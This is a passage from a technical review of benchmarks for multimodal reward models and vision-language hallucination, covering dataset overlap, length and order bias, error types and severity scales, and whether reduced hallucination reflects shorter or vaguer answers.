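In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) present 5,211 pairs covering general questions, specialist knowledge, mathematics and code, safety, and short questions about images. They did not select pairs by whether judges got them wrong. For the longer replies, they hired experts, offering $250 an hour, and had three people examine each example.

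For general questions, the annotators decided whether each reply was correct and then which was better. Pairs with only one correct reply test whether a judge can recognise correctness, and the other pairs test whether it shares people's preferences. VL-RewardBench doesn't make this distinction.

In trial runs, some annotators objected to details that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was oil or water. Yasunaga and colleagues told them to focus on major errors and omissions, and unanimous agreement about correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

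Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall accuracy, 72.0%, followed by GPT-4o with 71.5%. All eight judges in the study were worse at finding the reply without a major error (correctness) than at predicting which reply people prefer (preference). GPT-4o, for example, scored 62.6% on correctness and 69.0% on preference. The major errors include faulty reasoning and wrong facts as well as hallucinations, and the test has no separate score for hallucination.

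Two later tests extend the method. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,725 pairs involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair comes with a written criterion for what counts as better, and the correct verdict can be a tie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among the existing models, at 66.5%. Multimodal RewardBench 2 adds tasks in which the replies contain images. Khanbayov and Kurban cite scores of 75% to 80% for the strongest model and over 90% for people.

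MM-RLHF-RewardBench covers long answers, short answers, multiple choice, safety and video. Zhang and colleagues describe its two scores. "Acc" is ordinary pairwise accuracy, while "Acc+" counts a sample as correct only if the judge gets every pair in it right. If a sample has three pairs and the judge gets two right, the judge scores 67% on Acc and 0% on Acc+ for that sample.

The published percentages are consistent with a test of 170 pairs in 46 samples. An Acc+ of 80.4% would then be 37 of the 46 samples, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Small differences in Acc+ would therefore mean very little.

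### Scores since 2024

Reward models trained specifically for the task soon overtook GPT-4o. R1-Reward writes out its reasoning before choosing a reply. BaseReward gives each reply a numerical score, and its best version averages the scores of two models. The table shows overall accuracy in per cent:

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 72.8 | 58.2 |
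| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3 | 73.6 | 82.4 |
| R1-Reward | 71.9 | 82.2 | 80.6 |
| BaseReward | 84.4 | 73.6 | 92.9 |

The middle column uses the 4,711 public pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, since a licence prevents the release of the other 500. Zhang and colleagues list lower figures for GPT-4o (70.8%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (71.9%) because they apparently averaged over categories for these two judges but over pairs for BaseReward. Averaging over pairs for all three removes BaseReward's lead over Claude.

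BaseReward has a reported score of 91.7% on the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench. The reported percentages fit a hallucination group of 448 pairs instead of the original 749, with the others moved to the general group. The 91.7% therefore can't be compared with GPT-4o's 67.6%.

Two reward models from 2026 score lower than BaseReward on VL-RewardBench. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VL-MDR, which scores separate aspects of a reply. It reached 73.1% overall and 75.2% on the 749 hallucination pairs. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains only a tiny scoring layer on top of an unchanged 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. This model reached 72.4% overall and 81.0% on the hallucination pairs. Both papers compare their results with general models from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show how well the leading models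 of late 2026 would do as judges.

### Overlap between training and test pairs

Some of the progress on VL-RewardBench may come from training reward models on its test pairs. The benchmark draws on RLHF-V, RLAIF-V, POVID, VLFeedback and WildVision, which developers also use for training. VL-MDR was trained on data from four of the five, R1-Reward on data from RLHF-V and VLFeedback, and BaseReward on data from RLAIF-V.

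In their October 2026 study, Li and colleagues measured how much VL-RewardBench overlaps with RLAIF-V by looking for near-identical images and identical prompts. They found matches for 326 of the 1,247 pairs (26%) in the version of VL-RewardBench they used. On these pairs, models trained on RLAIF-V scored 80%, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on it. On the other 921 pairs, the models trained on RLAIF-V had no advantage.

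The overlap can change which model comes out ahead. The researchers trained two reward models based on the same 2-billion-parameter model, one on RLAIF-V and the other on correct captions paired with copies containing an inserted error:

| Training pairs | All test pairs | Without the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| Captions with inserted errors | 70.9% | 74.7% |

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on RLAIF-V alone. It scored 92.4% on their hallucination group, so they recommend the dataset for improving hallucination detection. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, however, it scored 72.4%, while the same model trained on R1-Reward's data scored 89.4%. Part of the 92.4% may therefore come from test pairs that resemble the training data.

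Removing duplicates doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can also learn habits that work only within one dataset. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models separately on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. The models averaged 91.4% on new pairs from the dataset they had trained on, but 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The POVID model scored 100% on new POVID pairs but as low as 47.8% on pairs from the other datasets.

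### Removing the image

If a judge relies on such habits, it may not need the image at all. Li and colleagues checked this by removing the image from the test, or from both training and testing. The percentages are for new pairs from the same dataset:

| | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image present throughout | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Removed for the test only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
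| Removed for training and test | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Models that had never seen an image lost only 1.2 points on average. The errors that GPT-4V inserted into POVID's rejected replies often describe things the question didn't ask about, so a model can learn to penalise irrelevant descriptions without checking whether they are true. After the researchers slightly reworded both replies in one such pair, the reward model preferred the wrong one.

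They also used a text-only reward model to divide pairs from other datasets into those it got right and those it got wrong. The ordinary reward model, which also received the image, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong, so it was often relying on the same clues in the text. Some of this gap could be because those pairs were harder, but an image should help most when the text is misleading.

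None of these tests used VL-RewardBench. For that benchmark, Khanbayov and Kurban cite a finding that giving judges the image raises their accuracy by less than 5%. This could mean the text contains enough clues to answer, or that the judges make poor use of the image. Poor use of the image is probably part of the explanation, since many judges score below 50% on the hallucination pairs even with the image.

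Khanbayov and Kurban tested more directly whether judges use the image. They took a piece of reasoning with one false statement about an image and edited the image to make the statement true. A judge that checks the image should then change its verdict. They also re-encoded the image without changing its content, which should not affect the verdict. Their score is the share of verdicts that change after the edit minus the share that change after the re-encoding. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, while one that changes 55% of its verdicts after the edits and 5% after the re-encodings scores 0.50.

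On four small sets of questions, mostly about charts and optical illusions, GPT-4o averaged 0.43 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, averaged 0.70. Llama 3.2 Vision averaged −0.01, but a low score doesn't prove that a judge ignores images, because the judge may have missed the edit. On one set of 22 questions, Llama scored 0 even though it always preferred the correct reasoning over the false version when given the original image. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend reporting both results.

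### Reply length and order

Length is one of the clues a judge can use without looking at the image. Li and colleagues found that the chosen reply was the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 31.5% of POVID pairs. A judge that always chose the longer reply would be 67.8% accurate on RLHF-V, and one that always chose the shorter reply would be about as accurate on POVID. When they balanced the lengths in the test sets, their text-only models became only slightly less accurate, so the text must contain other clues.

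In VL-RewardBench, the differences in length between chosen and rejected replies are centred on zero, so a judge that prefers longer or shorter replies shouldn't get a higher overall score for it. Multimodal RewardBench is more vulnerable to judge bias. One of its safety tasks pairs an image of a person with a question such as whether they are rich or poor, and the correct reply is that this is unclear.

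*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports scores on this task for two reward models built the same way from different sizes of Qwen3-VL. The smaller model scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to reply length, since the smaller model tended to score shorter replies higher and the larger model did the opposite. The task also affected their ranking. The smaller model led 70.8% to 65.9% on the whole benchmark, but the larger one led 65.8% to 60.2% on the five categories the researchers consider informative.

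Judges that read both replies together can also favour whichever comes first or second. Testers usually randomise the order to counter this, as VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench do. A judge that always picks the first reply then scores about 50%, the same as one that guesses. Randomising doesn't show how strong the bias is, however. To measure that, the tester has to present each pair in both orders and count how often the verdict changes.

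Zhang and colleagues found R1-Reward very sensitive to the order of the replies, so using it takes a lot of computation. To rank eight replies, they had it compare every pair in both orders, a total of 56 comparisons. Reward models such as BaseReward score each reply separately, so order can't affect the scores.

### Whether a higher score means better choices

Developers often use a judge to pick the best of several replies by the same model. Li and colleagues tested whether a judge's score on VL-RewardBench predicts how well it does this. Two models each wrote eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, and each of six judges picked one answer from each set. When GPT-4o chose, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. The correlation between a judge's VL-RewardBench score and the improvement from using that judge was 0.946 for one model and 0.914 for the other.

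The correlations are high, but with only six judges, the 95% confidence interval around 0.914 runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. MMMU-Pro also supplied some of the reasoning pairs in VL-RewardBench. Most importantly, MMMU-Pro consists of multiple-choice exam questions, so the experiment measures how well judges recognise correct answers, not whether they can find the description with the fewest hallucinations.

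The October 2026 study tested descriptions and got quite different results. Li and colleagues trained two reward models on captions with inserted errors, which they chose using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. One model learned from errors that lowered the CLIP score and the other from errors that did not. On five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the two were practically tied, at 60.3% and 59.7%.

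| Errors used in training | Hallucination (VL-RewardBench) | Reasoning (VL-RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP noticed them | 78.4% | 56.8% |
| CLIP did not notice them | 72.0% | 63.4% |

The first model was 6.4 points better on hallucination and 6.6 points worse on reasoning, so averaging the two scores would hide the difference. The cause is less clear because the two sets of errors differed in position as well as visibility. CLIP reads only the beginning of a long caption, and many of the errors it missed came later in the text.

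The researchers then trained another reward model on 3,462 pairs of replies by the models it would later have to choose between. For captions, the better reply was the one without false objects, according to CHAIR. The remaining 70% of the pairs were correct and incorrect answers to questions. The table shows what happened when reward models picked one of 16 captions, averaged over four tests:

| How the caption is chosen | Captions with a false object | VL-RewardBench score |
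|---|---|---|
| The model's default caption | 37.1% | – |
| Reward model trained on inserted errors | 39.7% | 68.2% |
| Reward model trained on models' own replies | 32.1% | 61.5% |
| Best possible choice | 7.7% | – |

The reward model with the lower benchmark score chose better captions. According to the paper's abstract, it scored lower on every reward benchmark, but in the detailed results it scored 53.9% on the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 53.3% for a model trained on inserted errors. A larger version trained on both kinds of pair also did slightly better on VL-RewardBench than one trained only on inserted errors. A model can therefore score well on benchmarks and also choose good captions, but doing one doesn't guarantee the other.

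CHAIR both labelled the training captions and measured the result, so the improvement only shows that the chosen captions mentioned fewer false objects of the kinds CHAIR covers. They may have had just as many errors in colour or position. The reward model's choices were also far from the best possible.

A further experiment helps to explain why reward models trained on inserted errors choose poorly. Li and colleagues added altered copies of some captions to the 16 candidates. The reward models scored the original above a copy with a single inserted error at least 93% of the time, but failed to pick the most truthful of the real captions. An error is easier to spot when the rest of the text is identical, whereas real captions also differ in wording, length and what they describe.

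## Which errors the datasets record and which they miss

A judge's score on a set of preference pairs applies only to the kinds of error in those pairs. RLHF-V and VL-RewardBench each include a count of error types, and the counts differ substantially.

### Types of error

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues sorted the annotators' corrections by type. For VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues gave 895 pairs one tag each. The examples in this table are invented:

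| Type | Example of an error | RLHF-V | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Mentions a chair in a room without one | 41.2% | 59.3% (531) |
| Position | Puts a dog to the left of a sofa when it is on the right | 20.3% | Counted under recognition |
| Number | Mentions two buses when there are three | 16.5% | 6.7% (60) |
| Attribute | Calls a black car blue | 10.0% | 7.7% (69) |
| Action | Describes a seated man as walking | 5.3% | No separate tag |
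| Recognition | Misreads a shop sign | No separate type | 20.6% (184) |
| Other | Calls an oil painting a photograph | 6.8% | 5.7% (51) |

Other datasets record less. The feedback in HSA-DPO classifies errors into three types (object, attribute and relationship), and M-HalDetect marks inaccurate words but not the type of error.

The shares differ partly because the RLHF-V team counted corrections and the VL-RewardBench team counted pairs. A description that invents one object and misplaces three others adds one object correction and three position corrections to RLHF-V, but a pair in VL-RewardBench gets a single tag however many errors the rejected reply has.

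The prompts also affect which errors a dataset records. Many RLHF-V prompts ask for a detailed description, and one asks how the elements of the image "relate to each other in terms of positioning or composition". A model answering that prompt has to make many statements about position, so it has more chances to get one wrong.

Four small models misjudged every tagged pair in VL-RewardBench, so each error type's share partly reflects which errors those models overlook. For example, if object errors made up 40% of a pool of pairs and the models missed them twice as often as other errors, object errors would make up 57% of the selected pairs.

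Finally, the categories differ in what they cover. "Recognition" in VL-RewardBench covers text, positions, scenes and faces, so its 20.6% is not comparable with the 20.3% for positions in RLHF-V. *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same six types as RLHF-V and puts misread text under "miscellaneous". It also counts mistaking one object for another as an object error, which could be either an existence or a recognition error in VL-RewardBench. For all these reasons, neither set of shares estimates how often models make each kind of mistake in ordinary use.

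### Errors depend on the model

Models also differ in the mistakes they make. On MHumanEval, the 146-prompt test from *RLHF-V*, people recorded the share of replies with each type of error:

| Model | Object | Position | Number | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 46.6% | 21.2% | 19.9% | 80.8% |
| Muffin | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| RLHF-V | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4V | 22.6% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 45.9% |

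Muffin invented objects less often than LLaVA but got numbers wrong more often. The RLHF-V model did about as well as GPT-4V on objects and better on positions, but more of its replies contained some hallucination than GPT-4V's did. RLHF-V's error rates for objects, positions and numbers add up to 43.8%, so at least 11.7% of its replies had only other kinds of error, such as wrong colours or actions. A test limited to those three types would have missed these replies.

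The errors in a preference dataset come from the particular models that generated its replies. Yu and colleagues report in the supplement to *RLAIF-V* that Muffin generated 38.7% of the replies in the public version of the RLHF-V data, the original LLaVA (LLaVA 1.0) generated 28.8%, and three other models generated the rest. None came from LLaVA 1.5, which many researchers use to test training methods.

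The negative correlation between LLaVA 1.0 and LLaVA 1.5 comes from their average ratings on MMHal-Bench's eight question types. The table shows the ratings for four of the types, where higher is better, and the correlation over all eight:

| Model | Attribute | Absent object | Comparison | Counting | Correlation with LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 3.83 | 2.08 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
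| LLaVA 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.75 | 1.58 | −0.08 |
| Muffin | 1.92 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.67 | −0.09 |
| OmniLMM | 4.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 2.42 | 0.81 |

LLaVA 1.5 did best on attribute questions, which were among LLaVA 1.0's weakest. Yu and colleagues conclude that RLHF-V's data is much less effective for LLaVA 1.5 because the models that wrote most of that data have different weaknesses from LLaVA 1.5.

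The evidence for this is weak. Both negative correlations are close to zero, and with only eight points, the 95% confidence interval around −0.08 runs from about −0.7 to 0.7. Without the attribute questions, the correlation between the two LLaVA models would be 0.32. MMHal-Bench is also a poor test of LLaVA 1.0's profile, because its designers picked questions that an early LLaVA had got wrong. But the 0.81 for OmniLMM suggests that two separately developed models can have similar weaknesses, so whether two models share a name does not reliably indicate whether their errors are interchangeable. Anyone using existing pairs to test a judge for a new model would do better to label a sample of that model's errors and compare their types with those in the pairs.

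### Questions with a false premise or no answer

Some errors rarely appear in preference pairs because the prompts don't provoke them. For example, a model asked whether a man's earrings are gold or silver may choose a metal even if he isn't wearing earrings. A request to describe the photograph doesn't provoke this error because it contains no assumption about what the photograph shows.

If both replies accept a question's false premise, one saying gold and the other silver, neither should be the chosen reply. Li and colleagues discarded pairs in which both replies were wrong, so VL-RewardBench would not include a question whose false premise both models accepted.

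In *HaloQuest* (2024), Wang, Bingham and colleagues set out to write questions that provoke hallucinations. The dataset has 7,748 questions about 3,157 images, some of them photographs and others made by image generators. People and language models wrote three kinds of question:

- False premise: what colour is the flag on top of the building? (There is no flag.)
- Insufficient context: how many wheels are on the back of the camper? (The back is out of view.)
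- Visually challenging: what is the last letter on the sign? (It is a D.)

The researchers had existing models try the questions, then removed or rewrote the easy ones. They kept 608 questions for testing. People checked the models' free-text answers, with these results for accuracy:

| Model | False premise | Insufficient context | Visually challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (13B) | 2.3% | 2.5% | 30.6% |
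| BEiT-3 | 24.1% | 9.1% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4 | 64.7% | 80.6% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.4% | 91.0% | 57.3% |

LLaVA almost never objected to a question, although it correctly answered nearly a third of the visually challenging ones. The commercial models showed the opposite pattern and did worst on fine visual detail. They answered only the questions about images without people, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of the other models.

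The overall score on HaloQuest can be misleading because 425 of the 608 test questions have a false premise or too little context. A model that answered every question with "the image doesn't show that" could score about 70% without looking at any image. It would score poorly on the visually challenging questions, so readers need to check the score for each of the three question types.

Training data may teach models to accept false premises. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) points out that every question in one training set, Vision-OPD-6K, is about an object that is in the image. In the paper's examples, models trained on such questions accepted false premises, such as one that confused a bicycle with a scooter. A model trained to describe images identified the actual object and rejected the question. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

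### Errors caused by the wording of the question

HaloQuest doesn't separate the effect of a false premise from that of poor eyesight, since each image may be hard for other reasons. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, address this with HalluScope, a benchmark published in April 2026 that asks four questions about the same photograph. For a picture of a baseball game, they are:

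1. Does the image contain a baseball bat? (It does.)
2. Is a statue present in the image? (It isn't, and nobody would expect one.)
3. Does the image contain a baseball cap? (It doesn't, but one would fit the scene.)
4. What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?

The researchers chose the missing cap by measuring which objects tend to appear together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often objects a and b share an image with how often they would do so by chance:

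PMI(a, b) = ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

If chairs are in 20% of images and tables are in 10%, they would appear together in 2% by chance. If they actually appear together in 8%, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is about 1.4. For each candidate object, Khayatan and colleagues added up its PMI with every object in the picture, then selected the absent candidate with the highest total.

HalluScope has two sets of 3,000 images from COCO. The table shows accuracy on the set that takes its objects from COCO's own labels:

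| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Expected absent object | Question assumes the expected object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

When asked whether an expected but absent object was in the image, LLaVA 1.5 answered correctly more than half the time, but when the question assumed the object was there, it almost always answered as if it were. POPE can't detect this weakness because it only asks whether an object is present. The labels may contain some errors, since a detection program and a vision-language model, rather than people, checked that the expected objects were absent.

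HalluScope has no question that assumes an unrelated object, such as one about the colour of the statue, so it can't show whether the assumption alone is enough to mislead a model. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, include such questions. Their benchmark, from October 2026, uses 258 COCO photographs, each paired with an absent object that resembles something in the picture. In one, there is a newspaper but no magazine. They tested ten models, five of them also in a mode that reasons before answering, and averaged all 15 results:

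| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is there a newspaper? (present) | 97.4% |
| Is there a magazine? (absent lookalike) | 77.8% |
| Where is the object? (absent and chosen at random) | 72.8% |
| Where is the magazine? (absent lookalike) | 43.5% |

A false assumption in the question thus causes errors even about objects chosen at random, and many more when the object resembles something in the picture. In the five models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning lowered accuracy on questions that assumed such a similar object was present from 60.9% to 40.2%. When the models were asked directly whether the object was there, reasoning raised their average accuracy slightly, from 79.3% to 81.2%. The researchers think that models use the reasoning to turn weak visual evidence into support for the object in the question.

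Some of these failures may be harmless. A person who asks where the magazine is may have used the wrong word for the newspaper, and giving the newspaper's location could be more useful than objecting. The benchmark counts such an answer as a hallucination. It also didn't include any GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Objects missing from familiar scenes

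Models can also invent an object they expect in a scene, even when the question doesn't hint at it. *RLHF-V* measured how often models falsely mentioned the ten most common living-room objects, such as books and couches. LLaVA 1.5's rate was 25.2% over all test images but 41.8% on living-room images. GPT-4V's rate rose from 8.2% to 19.4%. The effect depends on the scene, since GPT-4V's rate for typical street objects was about the same on street images (4.6%) as overall (4.2%).

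Ordinary photographs offer few chances to see this error, because a kitchen usually does have a sink. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, therefore removed the expected objects. Their Masked-Object-Hallucination (MOH) benchmark, published in February 2026, took four steps to build:

1. A detection program finds an object in a COCO photograph.
2. Another program masks the object, and the two steps repeat until the detector no longer finds it.
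3. A vision-language model describes the masked image ten times. The image qualifies for that model if at least five descriptions mention the missing object.
4. The researchers keep only images that qualify for every model they used, which included LLaVA 1.5 and several Qwen models.

About 800 images remained. The most common inventions included sinks in bathrooms, boats by the water and trains on railway lines. The benchmark asks each model whether the missing object is visible, and separately asks for a detailed description. The table compares the results for versions of LLaVA 1.5 7B with their response-level rates on Object HalBench:

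| Version | False "yes" (MOH) | False mention in description (MOH) | False object in description (Object HalBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.2% | 68.6% | 52.7% |
| HA-DPO | 45.2% | 63.4% | 37.0% |
| SENTINEL | 38.3% | 38.8% | 5.5% |
| HII-DPO | 28.1% | 18.8% | 4.0% |

SENTINEL, an earlier training method, almost eliminated false objects on Object HalBench, but its descriptions on MOH still mentioned the missing object 38.8% of the time. A model with a low rate on ordinary photographs can therefore still mention objects that are absent but typical of the scene. HII-DPO, the paper's own method, had an advantage on MOH because it trains on different photographs with objects masked in the same way.

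The MOH rates don't estimate everyday error, because LLaVA 1.5 helped to select the images, which made a high rate for the original version almost certain. A mask also leaves a visible gap, and a person who saw a covered patch in a bathroom might reasonably guess that it hid a sink. The yes/no question rules out such guesses because it is limited to visible objects, but a request for a description does not.

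### How serious an error is

Even when a pair contains the right kind of error, the label doesn't record how serious the error is. A rejected reply gets the same label whether it misstates the colour of a cushion or of a traffic light. Several recent papers try to grade severity, but they define it differently.

Alqahtani and colleagues use the grades in HSA-DPO's feedback, where a minor error counts as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a major one as 3. A reply's severity is the average grade of its errors. A reply with one major error scores 3, but a reply with one major and two minor errors scores (3 + 1 + 1)/3, or 1.67. Because the average describes the typical error in a reply, it can fall as the reply gets worse.

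Xu and colleagues instead grade each sentence by how many types of error it has and how hard the model finds them to recognise:

severity = recognition score × type score

The recognition score is 0.5 if the model admits the error when asked, 1 if it does so only after reading GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it never does. The type score starts at 1, rises by 0.5 for each additional type of error, and is multiplied by 1.2 if one of them is an object error. In the paper's example, a model writes that a child is sitting behind a woman, when two children are sitting next to her. The sentence has errors of number and position, and the model never admits them, so its severity is the product of the two scores, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The same model calls a black car blue but admits the mistake when asked, which gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Getting the colour of a traffic light wrong and admitting it when asked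 would also score 0.5, though the consequences could be much worse.

Other scales measure how strongly a model commits to a false statement. *Tone Matters* (2026) has GPT-4o mini grade replies from 1 to 5 by how confident and specific the invention is. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar scale, on which hallucination begins at level 3 with a tentative guess. The judge grades replies without seeing the image, which works because every prompt is about something absent from it. This wouldn't work for ordinary descriptions, because the judge would first have to find out what was false.

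*Visual Multi-Agent System* (2025) comes closest to measuring consequences. Its judge sees the image and the correct answer and gives a score from 0 to 100. Clear but localised errors get 21 to 40, while errors that significantly affect part of the answer or its main reasoning get 41 to 60. The scale measures how much an error affects the answer, not how much it harms the person who relies on it. Alqahtani and colleagues likewise caution that their grades are not a calibrated measure of real-world risk.

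It is also unclear whether severity grades improve training. Alqahtani and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 on the same pairs with and without severity weights. On Object HalBench, 38.0% of its descriptions contained a false object with the weights and 37.7% without them. On AMBER, another automatic test, the hallucination rate was 25.1% with the weights and 25.2% without them. But neither test weights errors by severity, so a model that made fewer serious errors and more trivial ones could have got the same scores.

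### Beyond everyday photographs

Much of this evidence comes from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes used by Object HalBench, POPE, M-HalDetect, HalluScope, PVFH-Bench and MOH. VL-RewardBench draws on more varied sources, but its reviewers removed poor-quality images and questions that need more than graduate-level knowledge. This filtering made the labels more reliable but also excluded blurred snapshots and many specialist medical images.

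Models can make mistakes on documents and charts that the usual error types describe badly. If a model reads 45% off a bar that stands at 54%, it hasn't invented an object or miscounted anything, and the mistake would probably fall under "miscellaneous" in Xu and colleagues' scheme. *ChartHal* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) defines separate hallucination categories for charts and includes 1,062 human-validated test samples. GPT-5 answered only 34.46% correctly, and several existing methods for reducing hallucination had notable limitations on charts. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that progress on photographs carries over to charts.

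*Med-RewardBench* (2025) tests judges and reward models on 1,026 medical cases covering 13 organs and 8 hospital departments. Experts labelled the replies on six separate dimensions. Experts are essential because ordinary annotators can see that a photograph has no bench in it, but usually can't tell whether a scan shows a tumour.

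## Telling fewer errors from shorter or vaguer answers

A model's score can improve even if the model is no better at reading images. Shorter answers give it fewer chances to make a mistake, while a judge that also rewards useful detail may rate longer answers higher even though they contain just as many mistakes.

### Fewer claims, fewer errors

In the limitations section of *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun and colleagues concede that "short or evasive responses can inadvertently attain high scores" on MMHal-Bench. On the benchmark's scale, an uninformative reply with no false statements scores higher than a very informative one with a single error.

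How much a short reply gains depends on the measure. Suppose one reply makes three claims, one of them false, and another makes ten claims, two of them false:

| Measure | Three claims | Ten claims | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a hallucination | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| False claims | 1 | 2 | Three claims |
| Share of claims that are false | 33% | 20% | Ten claims |
| True claims | 2 | 8 | Ten claims |

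Now suppose the model shortens the ten-claim reply by keeping three of its claims at random. It has a 47% chance of dropping both false ones, so the response-level rate for such replies falls from 100% to 53%. The average number of false claims falls from 2 to 0.6. Of the three error measures, only the share of false claims doesn't improve on average, staying at 20%. But a model that drops its least certain claims, such as those about small objects in the background, can lower that share too. Only the number of true claims, which falls from eight to at most three, reflects the lost content.

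In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that reduce hallucination also make models mention fewer of the real objects in an image. They applied six methods, all of which change how a trained model chooses its words, to three models of about 7 billion parameters each. Errors and the share of real objects mentioned tended to fall together, with a correlation of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER, an automatic test of image descriptions. They call this "risk suppression".

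The correlations are less certain than they look. If they come from the seven points plotted for LLaVA-NeXT (six methods and the unmodified model), the 95% confidence interval around 0.73 runs from about −0.05 to 0.96. There were also exceptions. Two methods, CAAC and CEI, reduced hallucination on CHAIR without mentioning fewer real objects, though members of the same team developed both. Two others, VCD and M3ID, made the descriptions longer and added both real and false objects.

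Fazli and colleagues also used MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions that can't be answered without the image. A model can't improve its score on these by writing less. On questions about fine visual detail, only two of the 18 combinations of method and model gained more than one point, and most lost accuracy. This suggests that the methods did little to help the models read images. But none of the methods used preference training, so the study doesn't show whether models trained on preference pairs behave the same way.

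### Comparing replies of similar length

One possible control is to limit the length of every reply. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) did this for a method that also shortens captions. With captions limited to 64 tokens, the method reduced the share of captions with a false object from 28.0% to 21.5%. The paper concludes that shorter captions can't explain the whole reduction.

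The captions still differed in length, averaging 49.5 words for the original model and 27.9 for the modified one. If false objects appeared at a constant rate per word, about 17% of the original model's captions would contain one at 28 words. That is below the modified model's 21.5%, so length could explain the entire reduction. The estimate is rough, because a complete 28-word caption may mention more objects than the first 28 words of a longer one. Cutting the original model's captions to the same number of words and rescoring them would give a clearer answer.

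*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) has stronger evidence because it measures hallucination at several reply lengths. Its preference-trained version of LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated less at 80% of the maximum length than the original did at 40%, while mentioning a comparable share of the real objects. Shorter replies therefore can't explain the improvement.

Preference training doesn't always shorten replies much. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) reports that LLaVA 1.6 averaged 164 tokens per reply on Object HalBench before direct preference optimization and 160 afterwards. But similar length doesn't rule out vaguer answers, because a model can replace a detail that might be wrong with a remark about the scene's peaceful mood and use just as many words.

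### More detail, higher ratings

The opposite problem appears in Sun and colleagues' own results on MMHal-Bench. They compared two sizes of their model before and after training on human preferences, which produced LLaVA-RLHF.

| Model | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | Hallucination rate before | Hallucination rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1.76 | 2.05 | 67% | 68% |
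| 13 billion parameters | 2.43 | 2.53 | 55% | 57% |

With 96 questions, the changes in the hallucination rate amount to one or two replies, too few to show that training increased hallucination, but there is also no sign that training reduced it. The mean score can rise even when the hallucination rate doesn't fall, because a reply with an error scores 2 if it is very informative and 1 if it is somewhat informative.

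The larger model's average rating rose from 1.75 to 2.67 on questions about absent objects and from 1.50 to 2.25 on detailed descriptions. It fell from 3.25 to 2.25 on counting. Each type has only 12 questions, so these changes are uncertain, but a small rise in the overall mean can hide large changes in both directions.

Three evaluators compared replies to 96 questions from the trained and untrained versions of the 13-billion-parameter model, without knowing which version had written them. They preferred the trained version 49 times and the untrained one 11 times, with 36 ties. This is consistent with the unchanged hallucination rate, because a reply can be more useful overall without having fewer errors.

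The trained model's answer about the airport photograph shows how extra detail can go beyond the evidence. The model identified the airport as George Bush Intercontinental and said a sign in the background gave its name. The name may be right, but the slogan in the reference answer mentions only Houston, which has two large airports.

### Added facts and a length penalty

Sun and colleagues also compared ways of training the smaller model. They used MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench, on which GPT-4 rates a model's answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4:

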